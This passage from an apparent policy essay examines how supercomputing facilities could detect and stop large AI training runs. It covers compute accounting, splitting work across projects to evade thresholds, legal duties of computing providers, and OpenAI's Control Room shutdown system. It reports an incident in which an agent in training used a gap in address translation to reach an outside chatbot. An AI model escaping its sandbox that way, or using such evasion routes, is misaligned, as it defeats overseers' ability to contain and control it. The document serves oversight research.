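The fine-tuning run is more worrying, because 520,000 node-hours could fit within a large award. If someone had already released a powerful model's weights, a project could retrain the model for a harmful purpose with only about five times the computing time of the 100,000-node-hour project.

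Heim and colleagues estimate that reaching 10²⁶ operations in 90 days takes about 60,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips running at 34% of their peak speed. That looks high, because about 38,000 would be enough at the same percentage of the chip's listed speed for ordinary 16-bit arithmetic. With either number of chips, a company could finish in less than half the time Frontier would need.

The developers of Apertus, an open language model with 70 billion parameters, trained it on Alps, a public supercomputer at CSCS in Switzerland. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli et al., 2026) describes this as a first for academia at that size. The developers used about 15 trillion tokens. At roughly six operations per parameter per token, training took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a little under two-thirds of the EU threshold.

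CSCS knew about this training run without searching its logs. *Apertus* (2025), the model's technical report, credits a CSCS grant under project a06, and many CSCS staff helped write the engineering account. They had to remove storage bottlenecks and stabilise the network between nodes before the machine could train a model that large. A secret project would have had to solve the same problems alone or explain to the staff why it needed help.

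### Does it happen where a facility can see it?

Logs from public facilities would be of little help in overseeing advanced AI. Heim and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the most advanced AI research took place at the largest cloud and technology companies or in partnership with them, and public facilities' logs contain nothing about those companies' data centres. The Genesis Mission may bring more AI work to the national laboratories, but the companies that supply its models train them elsewhere.

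Even perfect logs at every public supercomputer would miss most of the training that compute governance is meant to oversee. Facilities could still help by testing the methods. A national laboratory can work with its real users to test a system for declaring and measuring large training runs, publish how often it fails, and give regulators a tested design to use with private companies. Those companies would have less reason to cooperate. Heim and colleagues point out that when a developer and a computing provider are close partners or part of the same company, both gain from false reports.

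When an agent's model runs on an AI company's servers, the facility can see the agent's commands but not the model's internal activity. The facility can see more if it runs an open-weight model on its own nodes.

Copies of a trained model's weights can also leave the facility. Shavit acknowledges that people can copy weights without detection and run them on consumer graphics cards. Even a facility that recorded every step of the training would have no record of how those copies were used. Shavit accepts this limit because enforcing rules on consumer hardware would mean monitoring people's personal computers.

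### Can the logs distinguish training from other work?

Classifiers can often identify AI training from hardware readings, but if they checked every job, their errors would overwhelm staff with alerts. Heim and colleagues think that even a 5% error rate may be too high if flagged jobs are reported to a regulator. They also note that most published tests used jobs that the researchers had run themselves, which were less varied than real users' jobs would be.

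Compute accounting, which Heim and colleagues also propose, is less ambitious and more reliable. The provider multiplies the number of chips a customer had by their speed and the hours of use. This gives an upper limit on what the customer could have trained, even if the provider doesn't know what the jobs were. A project that used 100,000 node-hours on Frontier can't have trained a model that takes 10²⁵ operations to train, regardless of its telemetry.

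A customer can disguise a job's pattern of power use or network traffic, though this usually slows the job, but the number of nodes it occupied is very hard to disguise. Slurm already records node counts, so a facility could calculate each project's usage without collecting anything new. Staff would then need to look closely only at the few projects large enough to matter.

Someone could get around this by splitting the work. To train a model with 10²⁵ operations on Frontier, they could divide the training among ten projects of 520,000 node-hours each. Each project would finish its share and pass the weights to the next. Some bank customers similarly break one large payment into several small ones to avoid a report.

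Staff at a single facility could catch this by adding up the computing used by projects that share members or exchange large files. It is harder if the ten projects are at ten facilities, because no facility's staff can see the total. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers also look at the rate of computing. A project that used half of Frontier for two days would have done only 4.6 × 10²³ operations, but at that rate it would reach 10²⁵ in 44 days, which is a good reason for staff to ask what the project is doing.

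If the parts ran at several sites at the same time, they would have to exchange data, and records of network traffic could reveal the connection. Someone who used small amounts of computing time at many sites, one after another, would still be hard to catch unless the facilities compared records. The national laboratories could do that more easily than competing companies could, because the Department of Energy oversees all the laboratories.

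None of these methods can show what data a model was trained on or whether its developer ran a safety test. Heim and colleagues say a provider currently can't verify such details without seeing the customer's code or data. Secure areas built into some newer chips may eventually let customers prove facts about a job without revealing the rest, but as of 2024, nobody had fully tested this in practice.

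### Can someone act in time?

Staff would have plenty of time to stop a training run that takes months. If they discovered a 219-day run in its third week, they could spend another week deciding what to do and still stop it before it was 15% complete. They would have much less time to stop fine-tuning, which may finish over a weekend, or an agent, which can do harm in minutes.

A developer can watch and stop a model more directly than any facility can. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), for example, describes detectors that check a model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated systems, which examine the model's reasoning and tool actions. A facility can't do this for a model that runs on someone else's servers.

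The monitoring requires about 20% as much computing as the model use it covers. If the proportion were the same at a facility, monitoring the 1,200-node-hour Aurora test would have taken another 240 node-hours.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes its safeguards from training to public release, including how it contains models during research and how it stops them. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on that document, OpenAI now trains its frontier models on clusters that are entirely cut off from the internet. It runs each job in a sandbox and uses a virtual machine to separate the job further from the hardware. It also has groups of its strongest models try to break out.

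To stop a model, OpenAI uses a central system that it describes in OpenAI's *Control Room*. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains the steps:

1. A monitoring model reads the reasoning and actions of the model under study and decides that a job should stop.
2. It sends the job's number to Control Room.
3. The next time the job asks the model for output, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission.
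4. The software refuses, so the model can't choose another action.

This takes up to 35 seconds, because the software briefly stores earlier permissions. If Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it, the software refuses every request until Control Room is working again. The method doesn't depend on each researcher remembering to write a stop function.

An incident on 20 September shows that a fast off switch isn't enough. An agent in training found a gap in the system that translates internet addresses and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began checking three minutes later, but the job didn't stop for another two and a half hours. Control Room can stop a job faster once people decide to stop it, but it can't shorten the time they take to decide.

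Under its August rules, OpenAI expected staff to pause a job if they couldn't rule out a serious breach within 30 minutes. If those rules covered this alert, staff missed the deadline by about two hours. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added blocks in two independent layers.

These are OpenAI's accounts of its own safeguards, and no outside body has reported how well Control Room works, so an independent record from a computing provider would be valuable. But a facility lacks the control that OpenAI has over its models. If the chemist's agent misbehaves, staff can cancel its jobs and kill its harness, but the model is still available on a company's servers, and the chemist's laptop could start another session. The company could cut off the model's output, but this wouldn't cancel a job that the agent had already submitted to Slurm.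 Both organisations would therefore need to act to stop the agent completely.

The American Science Cloud could build part of this for agents that reach their models through its gateway. If each request carried the run identifier that Slurm also stores, the gateway could refuse further output while the facility cancelled the jobs with the same identifier. That wouldn't help with agents that connect directly to a model provider, as most seem to do now.

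### Which legal duties reach computing providers?

Most of the rules apply to developers. The EU's AI Act imposes duties on the "provider" of a model, meaning whoever develops the model or puts it on the market, not whoever supplies the computers. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* lists some of the duties for models with systemic risk, which include reducing that risk, reporting serious incidents and protecting the model and its physical infrastructure.

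The duty to protect infrastructure could affect a facility indirectly, since a developer would need to know that the machine was secure enough. A facility could also become a provider if it helped to develop a model and released it in the EU. But the Act exempts models developed and used solely for scientific research, so much of the work on a research machine would fall outside it.

The 2023 US order, Executive Order 14110, went further in reaching computing providers. Heim and colleagues describe three separate duties:

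- Developers had to report large training runs, their security measures and the results of safety tests.
- Owners of very large computing clusters had to report where they were and how powerful they were. The limit was 10²⁰ operations per second, over six times Frontier's peak.
- Cloud companies had to identify foreign customers and report any who trained a model above the threshold.

In early 2024 the Department of Commerce proposed detailed rules for the third duty. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Even while it was in force, it didn't require providers to report on American customers, who make up much of the national laboratories' user base. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required operators of large clusters to check customers who bought enough computing to train a very large model, but the governor vetoed it.

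In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, a policy paper from October 2026, OpenAI asks governments to require AI developers, users, and the companies that host and run models to secure the systems they control. The proposal is about security and wouldn't require a supercomputing facility to look for AI training in its logs.

A facility can set conditions when it awards computing time, without waiting for a law. For example, it could require projects to declare in advance any plan to train a model with more than a million node-hours. On Frontier, a million node-hours is about 1.9 × 10²⁴ operations, which is well below the EU threshold but ten times the 100,000-node-hour project's award.

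Before renewing such a project's computing time, the facility could also ask for evidence that the training is safe. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run that trains a model by trial and error. Staff already read each principal investigator's proposal and progress reports, so this would add a section to those documents.

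### Privacy and research freedom

Sastry and colleagues warn that compute governance could threaten privacy, leak commercial secrets and concentrate power in the hands of whoever controls the computers. They recommend exempting small-scale computing and work unrelated to AI. At a scientific facility, that would exempt nearly everyone.

The danger is that a system built to find large training runs will gradually be used for other purposes. OLCF already has the right to read any file on its machines, whereas cloud companies normally can't look at a customer's code or data without permission or a legal order. If a government asked for reports on AI work, a facility could hand over far more than a cloud company could, including unpublished research. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers report only when they have reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. A facility could limit its report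 to the project, the amount of computing and the reason for suspicion.

Researchers may also avoid legitimate subjects if they expect to be questioned about them. Training a model to deceive people looks alarming in a log, even when a group does it to study how to detect deception. An advance declaration would protect that group, because staff would know the purpose before any alert. But if a second approval took months, the group might go to a private cloud where nobody would ask about the work.

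For large open models, extra rules that applied only to public machines, such as those at CSCS, would mostly affect developers who are already open about their work, while the largest training runs would continue in private data centres. Apertus, for example, had a named project, a public grant and a published account of its training, so a government had little left to discover.
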